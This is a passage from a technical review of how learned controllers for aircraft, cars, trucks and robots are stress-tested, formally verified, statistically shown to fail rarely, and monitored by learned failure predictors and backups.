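Researchers also ran two systems, ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one failed. Each search returned 27,000 flight paths. Only ACAS X failed in 28 paths from the first search, and only TCAS failed in 39 from the second. The same method could compare a retrained network with its previous version.

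### A camera network on a taxiway

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) applied the method to a learned controller. Once a second, a neural network used an image from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. A simple formula turned these estimates into a rudder command to steer the aircraft, which moved at 5 metres per second. The simulation had no pilot or backup.

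In 400 ordinary runs from random starting positions, the aircraft was never more than about a metre off the centreline after 20 seconds. The researchers then let the adversary alter the images and counted a deviation of more than 10 metres as a failure.

An image has too many pixels for a search to choose each one, even after the researchers had shrunk it to 8 by 16. They therefore used Marabou, a program for proving properties of neural networks, to find the pixel changes that would shift the rudder command the most without changing any pixel by more than a set amount. The adversary had to choose only that amount and the direction of the shift. With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1 and the adversary always using the full amount, the results included:

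| Largest change to a pixel | Seconds until failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |

With pixel changes of size 0.040, pushing constantly in one direction was enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. This failed at 0.035, but the search found that steering right and then sharply left worked. Random pixel changes of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 metres from the centre, even though the researchers tried 5,000 patterns at each step and used the most disruptive one.

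The researchers then looked for the cause. The altered images darkened the lines at the edge of the taxiway, and the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes. When they repeated the attack from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed in such a gap. An engineer can fix this weakness, for example by adding more training images of gaps.

The likelihoods are less useful because they depend on treating the disturbance in each second as independent. Each extra second then lowers the likelihood of a failure, so the strongest and shortest attack in the table is ranked the most likely. If the size of the disturbance were a single random draw for the whole run, which might suit a dirty lens, the weakest attack in the table would be the most likely.

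The search also did not always find the most likely failure. When the adversary could also choose weaker disturbances, with the maximum still at 0.035, the search returned failures with log-likelihoods between −214 and −250, even though the more likely sequence, at −147.9, was still available. "Most likely failure" therefore means the most likely one that the search found.

### Unavoidable crashes

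A search that is rewarded for collisions may learn to ram the car. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call this a false rejection, because the car fails a test that it could not have passed by braking or steering. They also describe false acceptance. For example, if the car can drive through a green light without changing speed, the test doesn't show whether it would have obeyed a red one.

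Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, try to filter out unavoidable crashes automatically. They tested two learned driving controllers on a simulated two-lane motorway, with no fallback and one other car as the adversary. A collision counts as valid only if the adversary kept a safe distance when it changed lanes or braked. For a car at speed v behind a slower car at speed u, they calculate this distance as

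(v² − u²) / 2a + vt + 5 metres,

where a is the braking of both cars and t the reaction time. They use 5 metres per second squared and 0.2 seconds. If the tested car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the adversary cuts in at 25, the safe distance is 38.5 metres.

Whether a crash counts as valid depends on these assumptions. With a reaction time of one second, the safe distance would be 62.5 metres, so a crash after a cut-in at 50 metres would change from valid to invalid. One of the published rules also looks too broad, because it discards any collision if the adversary accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane at any earlier moment, even if the tested car later caused the crash.

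Humeniuk and colleagues train an adversary that earns a large reward only for valid collisions. They then replay its successful manoeuvres from many different starting positions and speeds. They found 60% to 70% more valid failures this way than with the trained adversary alone.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead use the reward to keep scenarios plausible. Their adversary steers several ships towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system, and abrupt changes of course lower its reward. Most real ships also have a crew who could take over if that system failed.

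Discarding invalid crashes helps engineers find faults in the controller, but those crashes still count towards the overall risk. If other drivers do cut in at 20 metres, passengers can be hurt whether or not the car could have stopped. A tester might keep separate lists of valid and invalid crashes, and use the invalid ones to decide whether the car should leave larger gaps.

### Failures that exist only in the simulator

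A search for failures can also turn up failures caused by flaws in the simulator. If simulated tyres grip too little in bends, the search will find many skids that a real car would not have. Too much simulated grip is more dangerous for a machine without a fallback, because the search would miss real skids.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine many cheap simulator runs with a few expensive tests on the system of interest. From the expensive tests, they train a model that predicts how badly the system would do in a new scenario. They then use the simulator to correct that prediction. Suppose that the model predicts an average danger score of 0.4 for ten similar scenarios, for which the simulator gives 0.6. If another 100 simulator runs nearby average 0.7, and a change in the simulator's score usually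 goes with half as large a change in the real one, the corrected estimate is

0.4 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.45.

If the simulator's scores are unrelated to the real scores, the factor drops from 0.5 to zero and the simulator has no influence.

The method was tested on car motion planning, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a vision system that recognises vehicles. It found up to twice as many failures as other methods with the same number of resource-intensive tests. A failure meant a score beyond a threshold, not necessarily a crash, and the tests did not rely on a fallback to correct it. In the motion-planning and robot-arm tasks, the system used for the resource-intensive tests was itself a simulation, so only the other two tasks measured how well failures carry over to the real world.

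### Repeated discovery of one failure

In the braking example, a search could report crashes after eight missed frames, nine missed frames and so on. A thousand such reports would describe the same weakness and might not include the brake fault. The number of failures found is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search was.

One remedy is to sort the failures afterwards. Humeniuk and colleagues describe each crash as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking, and group crashes with similar sequences. About 200 failures for each controller fell into about 12 patterns. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) similarly sorted the failures of an experimental Boeing system and confirmed the cause of each kind with further tests. Retraining the network then eliminated several kinds of failure.

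Another remedy is to search for variety from the start. Parashar and colleagues prioritise scenarios that are far from those already tested, or that lie between known groups. This tests a wider range of scenarios, but the distance between scenarios is only a rough guide to whether their failures have different causes. On the taxiway, two nearly identical starting points led to different outcomes because only one path crossed the centreline in a gap.

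Testers can also sample failures in proportion to their probability instead of searching for the most likely one. One way is to train a diffusion model on disturbance sequences that led to failures or near misses. The model then turns random noise into new sequences of the same kind. With persistent misses in the braking example, an ideal sampler would return about one brake fault for every 48 overlooked obstacles, while a search for the most likely failure would return only overlooked obstacles. The sampler may still miss any kind of failure that no run in its training data came close to.

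### Passing a harder test but failing an easier one

A controller that passes a hard test can still fail an easier version of it. For example, a car that stops for a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead might not stop for one who steps out 25 metres ahead. Testers often assume this won't happen, so the easier test seems unnecessary. Li and colleagues call a controller "rational" if this assumption holds, and most of the eight open autopilots they tested were not rational.

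An autopilot chooses between manoeuvres, so it can pass a test with a tight gap and fail one with a wider gap. For example, a car waiting to cross a road might stay put when an approaching vehicle is 30 metres away and cross in time when the vehicle is 80 metres away. At 50 metres, the car might set off but accelerate too gently, and the vehicle would hit it.

A tester looking for the smallest safe gap therefore can't rely on the common shortcut of seeing the car pass at 30 and 80 metres and concluding that every gap in between is safe. The scores used in falsification can also mislead the search. In the braking example, the margin falls steadily with each missed frame, but at the crossing it drops suddenly when the car changes its plan. If a search makes small changes from either safe case, the score may show no sign of danger until the search reaches the crash.

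Li and colleagues found a related problem with tests that start partway through a manoeuvre. A car that completes an overtaking manoeuvre from the beginning may fail if started in the middle of it, because it may then choose a different plan. They call a controller "determinate" if this does not happen, and most of the eight autopilots lacked this property too. A successful run therefore does not show that the car would also drive safely if started from each point along the way.

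They conclude that testing cannot currently give strong enough guarantees for such autopilots, and recommend designing autopilots to have both properties. Their evidence comes from open autopilots, and commercial ones may behave more consistently. But without a fallback, a developer would need to demonstrate that consistency.

### What a proof can guarantee

If a search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Formal verification aims to remove this doubt by proving that every possible run satisfies the requirement. For a network in a closed loop, the usual method is reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once:

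1. The engineer specifies a set of starting states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. The tool computes a set that contains every command the network could give in those states.
3. It uses the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach by the next time step.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the end of the chosen period.

If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the machine is safe whichever state in the range it starts from, including states that nobody simulated.

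The braking car is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose it starts between 29 and 31 metres from the obstacle, at 14.5 to 15.5 metres per second. The worst case is the shortest distance combined with the highest speed, and even then the car stops with about 1.2 metres to spare if the network misses the first five frames. Five missed frames are therefore safe for every start in the range, while six cause a crash in the worst case. When a neural network chooses the braking, the worst case could be anywhere in the range, so the tool has to account for the whole range.

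The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at each step. A computed set may therefore touch the unsafe region even when the true set does not, so the tool must report "unknown" unless it can find an actual failure. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the excess, but the number of pieces grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

### What the tools could prove in 2025

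Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition between tools for this kind of proof. Five tools worked on 12 benchmark problems with up to 12 state variables. The periods covered ranged from about 1 to 40 seconds. In these four problems, the model contained no fallback:

| Problem | State variables | Network | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
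| Car keeping a safe distance | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | All five tools proved it |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 64 | 6 s | Two tools proved it |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 12 | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 5 s | Two tools proved it |
| Spacecraft limiting its speed while docking | 4 | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting range |

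The choice of method made a large difference on the quadrotor. The tool CORA took 30 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, another tool, split the starting range into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. A third, JuliaReach, succeeded only when the starting range was a hundred times smaller in each direction.

Training can also make a controller easier to verify. For the robot, the organisers included a second network trained on sets of uncertain states instead of single points. All five tools proved this network safe, and CORA's time fell from 423 seconds to 2.

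These proofs cover a small part of what a machine without a fallback would face. In the car's proof, each vehicle's starting speed lies within a range of only 0.2 metres per second. The quadrotor's proof assumes a level start, so it does not show that the quadrotor could recover from a tilt. The quadrotor's network has about 9,000 weights, while one of the robot-arm networks that Gao and colleagues tested has 7 billion. The controllers also receive the exact state of the machine, whereas a driving network has to work from camera images.

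A proof also depends on its model of the machine. For one pendulum, four tools proved that the controller met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fifth tool, immrax, treated the updates as continuous and found a violation. In a collision-avoidance problem based on ACAS X, the result similarly depended on how the pilot was assumed to carry out the network's advice. At one starting rate of descent, the aircraft stayed apart if the pilot chose a moderate acceleration but not if the pilot chose the worst one allowed.

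*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tries to extend proofs to controllers that use camera images, using the same taxiing problem as Julian and colleagues. It replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that produces runway images from the aircraft's position and heading and a few numbers that represent other variation. The verification tool then has to consider only these inputs, not every possible combination of pixels. The guarantee applies only to images the generative model can produce, so if the model never produces a skid mark or a reflective puddle, the proof does not cover a runway that has one.

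## How much testing would show that failures are rare?

A search for failures can show that a controller fails, but finding none doesn't show how rare failures are. To estimate a failure rate, engineers have to count failures in tests that match the conditions the controller will meet in service, or correct for the difference.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller completes n independent trials without a failure. If it fails each trial with probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

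(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a controller completes n trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is 3/n, because a higher probability would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The 99% bound is 4.6/n. If one trial fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Showing by testing that a controller meets the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require 3 billion failure-free hours. One machine running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 machines would need about 34 years.

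Good controllers can also fail the test. One that just meets the limit of one failure per billion hours would fail three times on average in 3 billion hours, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A controller ten times better would pass 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a controller would have to be about 58 times better than the limit.

### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

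Measuring the death rate takes much longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths to estimate the rate within 20% of its true value. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The injury rate is easier to bound because injuries are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough, though few fleets could drive that far without another driver hitting one of their cars.

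Koopman and Wagner get a similar figure from New York taxis, which had one death or serious injury per 134 million miles in 2015. Matching that record would take 401 million miles without a serious crash.

A manufacturer could finish sooner by using more than a hundred cars, but a fleet of 100,000 would have to be allowed on the roads before testing had shown that the cars were safe enough. In a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, the software engineering researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That fleet would reach 275 million miles in 110 days of driving. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock ask whether a car is safe enough to allow on the roads in large numbers.

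Test drivers make it harder to count the failures of a car without a fallback. Kalra and Paddock note that developers almost always put a trained operator behind the wheel, and work out afterwards what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. A clean record from such drives is evidence about the car and its operator together. To assess the controller alone, developers have to replay every takeover in simulation, so even road miles depend partly on a simulator.

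### Why testing alone falls short

Two papers from 1993 made the general case against using tests to demonstrate very low failure rates. Both are about conventional software, but their arguments don't depend on how the program was written.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the possible ways to show that failures are rare, starting with plain testing. If a flight computer is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and a single failure gives a poor estimate of the failure rate.

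They then considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the flight computer's target is equivalent to a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, engineers would reach that target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

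Feasible tests also could not show that redundant versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overstate the reliability of a three-version system by a factor of about 300.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how far a clean record should change an engineer's mind. They used Bayesian inference, in which evidence updates a prior belief. For an engineer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours will run for another t hours is

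t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance of running another million is about 0.1%. Even odds of running a billion hours without a failure require a billion failure-free hours of testing first. A stronger prior belief in the controller's reliability shortens the test, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. In one example, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, has to believe before testing that the median is already close to a million.

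Fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up first. While testers debugged one command and control system, its estimated mean time to failure rose 3.6-fold, but total test time rose nearly twelvefold.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the industrial software standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most demanding safety level, but another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

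Computers have since become much faster. Ten thousand simulators running at a hundred times real time would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster simulation has eased the old limit. They argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is faithful to real conditions and whether the program that marks each run as a pass or a failure is correct. If there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition in which the controller fails too often, no number of failure-free simulated hours can raise confidence above 90%.

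They also reject a claim that others often attribute to them, that testing can never support a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

### Importance sampling

Most simulated hours are uneventful and provide little information. Importance sampling means testing dangerous cases more often than they occur and correcting the estimate by weights. Let p(x) be the frequency of scenario x in service, q(x) its frequency in the test, and I(x) equal 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if not. After n runs, the estimated crash probability is

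(1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Each crash is weighted by p/q, so if the test includes a scenario a thousand times more often than it occurs in real use, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as q is above zero wherever a crash is possible.

Suppose another car cuts in very closely in one drive out of 10,000, and a learned controller with no fallback crashes in 1% of those drives. The probability of a crash from a close cut-in is then 10⁻⁶ per drive. Plain sampling would need about 100 million drives to find 100 crashes, enough to estimate that probability with a relative error of 10%.

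Now suppose the tester puts a close cut-in into half of all runs. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 20,000 runs there are 10,000 close cut-ins and about 100 crashes, so the estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The tester gets the same precision with one five-thousandth of the runs.

But the saving applies only to crashes that the tester thought of. The other 10,000 runs are ordinary drives with a weight of about 2. If none of them ends in a crash, the crash probability for ordinary drives could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which is 300 times the estimate.

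Suppose one in 100,000 ordinary drives ends in a crash for a reason nobody has considered. There is a 90% chance that the 10,000 ordinary runs contain no such crash, in which case the estimate is about 11 times too low. If one occurs, its large weight raises the estimate to about 10⁻⁴, which is roughly nine times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but most testers would get the low figure and have no sign that anything was wrong.

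### Weights over a long drive

A run's weight is the product of the weights at each step. If the tester makes a driver's unusual moves twice as likely at each of 30 steps, a run in which all 30 occur has a weight of about one in a billion. In long drives, a few runs with large weights can therefore dominate the estimate.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues addressed this with a method they called dense reinforcement learning. They trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for the car under test, but removed uneventful moments from the training data so that the drivers learned from the few that affect safety. The drivers behave normally the rest of the time, which keeps most weights at 1. Feng and colleagues reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

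### A commercial truck planner

By July 2026, researchers had used similar ideas to test a commercial product. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. They ran the software in simulation with no human driver. Its planner chooses paths by a hierarchy of rules and has safety overrides, so it is not a purely learned controller.

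In the main scenario, a car cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance along the road, and 0.2 metres plus 0.6% of the distance across it. Plain sampling produced no collision in 2,000 runs. A simple textbook driver model, like those earlier studies had used, crashed in 40% of its runs.

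Warner and colleagues then trained two methods for 1,000 runs each and evaluated them on another 300. Adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable failure, caused collisions in 94.6% of runs. The other method repeatedly retrains a diffusion model on the 30% of noise patterns that brought the vehicles closest together. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and much more probable under the noise model than those from adaptive stress testing. In four of the nine, the truck could no longer brake hard enough by the end to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

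Neither percentage is a crash rate. The study describes both methods as importance sampling but reports no weights that would convert the collisions into a probability. The only bound on the rate comes from the 2,000 collision-free runs, which by the rule of three put the collision probability below 0.15% per cut-in for this scenario and this noise.

The researchers chose a noise model as an upper limit instead of measuring a real sensor's noise. They argue that a truck whose sensors stay within that limit should be at least as safe. This covers the size of the errors but not how long they last, because the method treats successive errors as independent and so underestimates how often errors persist.

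### Subset simulation

Importance sampling requires some idea of where the dangerous cases are. Subset simulation finds its way to them by splitting one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For a car approaching obstacles, it works as follows:

1. The tester runs 1,000 scenarios drawn at their natural frequencies and records the smallest gap in each.
2. The tester keeps the 100 runs with the smallest gaps. The largest gap among them, say 8 metres, becomes the first threshold, and the probability of getting below it is about 0.1.
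3. The tester makes small random changes to the kept scenarios until there are 1,000 runs below 8 metres. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change keeps the scenarios at their natural relative frequencies.
4. The tester again keeps the closest 100, which sets a lower threshold, and repeats the process until the gap is zero.

If this takes six steps, the crash probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶,

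after only about 6,000 runs. Each step has a relative error of about 9.5%, and the six together have one of about 23%. Getting the total error down to 10% takes about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,000 altogether, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. These figures ignore the correlation between samples. A slightly changed scenario resembles the one it came from, so the true number of runs is higher.

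The method also needs a score that falls gradually. Many of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested could suddenly change their plans. With such a car, the first 100 runs kept may all lead towards a mild, familiar kind of near miss, in which case the tester discards the scenarios closest to the real danger.

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, reviewed research on testing with 21 practitioners at a large car maker. The practitioners said they already use subset simulation and similar techniques. Their main difficulty was the number of variables needed to describe a traffic scene.

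### Starting from prior evidence

Engineers already know something about a car before they test it on the road, and they could try to include that knowledge in their calculations. Zhao, Robu and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier calculations had ignored such knowledge, and that it could help considerably if the design justifies strong expectations of safety. But Bayesian inference normally needs a complete prior distribution, and engineers who have to invent one may choose one that makes the car look safer than it is.

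Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". It then assumes the least favourable distribution that agrees with the statement. Let θ be the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to, and p the rate that the engineers have to demonstrate. In a simple version, the least favourable case puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad car is most likely to have a clean record. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

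θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

With p at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε at a hundredth of that, reaching 95% confidence takes the following distances:

| Prior confidence in the lower rate | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

A prior confidence of 50% gives almost the same test distance as the rule of three. A prior confidence of 90% cuts that distance by three-quarters, and one below 50% increases it.

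*Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the method removes the risk of dangerously optimistic priors, but that some reliability targets remain too high to verify in practice. Demonstrating the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, for example, would take 755 million failure-free hours, even with 90% prior confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹¹.

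The method can use any prior evidence that someone can turn into a probability, but that conversion is its weak point. Engineers might want to use their past projects as evidence. If all n projects succeeded and an observer knows nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. If success means a hundredth of the human death rate, showing it by driving alone would take 27.5 billion miles without a death for each project.

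A verified backup is a good reason for high prior confidence, because engineers can analyse it before the car drives. Without one, developers have to rely on simulation, on proofs about small parts of the problem or on the record of similar networks. They are likely to start with a lower θ and so need more miles to reach the same confidence.

### Traffic frequencies and simulator errors

The weights in importance sampling are only as accurate as the frequencies used to calculate them. If close cut-ins are assumed to happen in one drive out of 10,000 but actually happen in one out of 2,000, the crash estimate is five times too low, and more simulated runs won't reveal the error. Measuring a frequency of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about 100 recorded cases, or a million drives. Most such recordings also come from traffic around human drivers, and people may behave differently around an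 automated car. For example, they might cut in more boldly ahead of a car that always gives way.

Errors in the simulator are harder to correct because nobody has a list of them. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) offer a way to apply a result from a model to a different system. They study a small racing car driving along a hallway and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, each steered by a neural network with no fallback in the model. They measure how close each simulated run comes to breaking a requirement, then allow for the difference between the simulated and real paths. If the simulated car always stays at least a metre from the wall, and the real car's path never differs by more than 30 centimetres, the real car stays at least 70 centimetres away.

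This works well for everyday differences, such as slightly worn tyres. Very rare failures remain a problem because engineers have to estimate the largest difference between the two paths from real runs. After 1,000 runs, by the rule of three, a larger difference could still occur in up to 3 runs in 1,000. For example, the real runs may never include a patch of ice that the simulator lacks.

### Evidence after retraining

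All these calculations assume that the system stays the same while engineers collect the evidence, but manufacturers often retrain learned controllers. Strigini agrees that such assumptions are normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because if the evidence cannot support a claim even under ideal conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

A bad bug fix can make a program worse by any amount. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix. The same applies to a retrained network.

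Suppose 100,000 cars each drive an hour a day at 25 miles per hour, and the manufacturer updates the network every eight weeks. Each version covers 140 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the upper bound for that version is about 2.1 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. The fleet could go for years without a death, and no version would have driven enough miles to show that its death rate is as low as the human rate.

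Engineers can still use the old version's miles as prior evidence for the new one, discounted by the chance that retraining made it worse. If that chance is 5%, confidence in the new version starts at no more than 95%, however many miles the old one drove. Strigini mentions later work that extends the Bayesian calculation to changes in the car or its use, but says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

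Simulated evidence is easier to renew. The recorded traffic frequencies and the simulator don't depend on the network, so a manufacturer can rerun the 20,000 weighted drives after every update. But the choice of which scenarios to oversample may go out of date. If testers oversampled cut-ins because the old network handled them badly, and the new one handles roadworks badly, the rerun will show an improvement and may miss the new weakness.

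### Practitioners' priorities

In Song and colleagues' review, four practitioners proposed twelve questions about testing automated driving, and five rated them from 1 to 5. The two questions with the highest average, 4.40, were how the choice between an end-to-end design and separate stages affects testing, and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The credibility of simulators came next at 4.20. Reusing safety evidence across retraining and software updates averaged 3.80. With only five raters, all from one company, small differences between these scores mean little.

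The researchers then looked for studies on the top two questions and selected 17. Sixteen generate critical scenarios, and the other deals with completeness. The subset-simulation study stands out among the sixteen because it estimates how probable a failure is.

The practitioners found most of the methods promising but doubted that some of the scenarios were realistic. Many of their company's scenarios are recordings that testers cannot freely change, and its systems do not yet support large-scale simulation of arbitrary scenarios. Both problems make it harder to use importance sampling and subset simulation, which require running thousands of altered scenarios. The review leaves open how to set a coverage target, how much coverage is achievable, how to measure it, and how that measure relates to safety.

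## Can a learned monitor or backup replace the missing fallback?

Testing alone can rarely show that a learned controller is safe enough to run unprotected, so engineers may add more networks to monitor it or take over from it. These networks need no driver or steering wheel, and unlike simple checks, they can work from camera images. But they also learn from data, so they may fail in the same situations as the controller.

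### Four substitutes

| Substitute | What it examines | When it acts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar input | Sensor data, compared with earlier successful runs | When the data differ too much | An alarm only |
| Failure predictor | Images, planned actions or values inside the controller | When the estimated risk passes a threshold | An alarm only |
| Several networks that vote | The same scene, processed by each network | All the time | The machine carries out the majority or middle command |
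| Second learned controller | The scene, through its own network | After an alarm | It steers until a monitor hands control back |

A detector or predictor helps only if something responds to its alarm. Unfamiliar input is also an unreliable sign of danger, because a lorry in odd colours may be harmless and the network may misread an ordinary wet road.

Failure predictors address danger more directly. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains one network on images from successful and failed robot runs to estimate the current risk. The system only raises alarms, but it can do so before the robot moves because a second network predicts how the robot's next movements would change the risk estimate.

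Voting works well for yes-or-no answers but less well for steering. If one network steers left around a parked van and another steers right, averaging their commands sends the car into the van. With three networks, using the middle command avoids this as long as two of them steer around the same side. Voting cannot correct an error that most of the networks share, and Gottschalk and colleagues found many shared errors even in classifiers trained on separate data.

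A second learned controller can serve as a backup by taking over from the first. One robot system, AEGIS, hands selected cases to a stronger learned policy, as Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) note in *RESCUE*. The stronger policy has to be better where the first one fails, and it has to start from whatever state the first one leaves the machine in. If it were better everywhere, the designer could use it all the time, unless it was too slow or expensive.

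### Warning time

Three figures describe how useful an alarm is:

- The missed-alarm rate is the share of failures with no alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm.
- The warning time is the time from the alarm to the last moment at which a safe action remains.

An alarm after that last moment is useless, so testers should count it as missed.

The last moment at which a backup can act in time depends on the action it takes. Suppose again that a car travels at 15 metres per second and an obstacle comes into view 30 metres ahead. If the backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it must start braking within 0.75 seconds to stop before the obstacle. An alarm after 0.4 seconds leaves a warning time of 0.35 seconds, which is enough if the backup needs 0.2 seconds to respond. If the backup brakes at only 4 metres per second squared, it must start within 0.125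 seconds, and the same alarm is too late.

For a robot arm, no simple formula gives the last safe moment, so Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured it. They saved the complete state of the simulator and the controlling network every 8 or 10 steps, then restored each state several times to test two responses. Either the network carried on, or a fixed script made the arm pause, release any object it was gripping and pull back before the network resumed. The script is rule-based, but a learned controller still has to finish the task. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

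In one failed run, the last recoverable state was at step 48, but the run continued until it timed out at step 220. An alarm at step 60 would have been too late, even though it was within the first third of the run.

One of the networks failed in 66 runs on varied tasks. Only 14 of these runs contained a state from which the network could recover by carrying on. With the script also available, 34 runs contained a recoverable state. In the other 32, neither response met the criterion at any saved state, so even a perfect alarm would have needed a better response. Under some other conditions, the script made recovery less likely.

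### How well learned monitors predict failures

Liu and colleagues compared several monitors by balanced accuracy and time of first alarm, using a network that completed 80.4% of its simulated robot-arm tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. Random alarms would score 0.5. The time of the first alarm is measured from 0 at the start of a run to 1 at the end, and a missed failure counts as 1.

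| Monitor | Signal | Balanced accuracy | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | Uncertainty about the action | 0.531 | 0.163 |
| STAC | Disagreement between sampled actions | 0.578 | 0.235 |
| RND | Departure from successful runs | 0.874 | 0.410 |
| SAFE-MLP | Values inside the controller | 0.869 | 0.378 |
| ReAP | Images and the proposed action | 0.865 | 0.395 |

Diff-DAgger gave the earliest alarms, but its accuracy was barely better than chance. Its figures imply a false-alarm rate of at least 77%, so the early alarms resulted from it raising an alarm in most runs.

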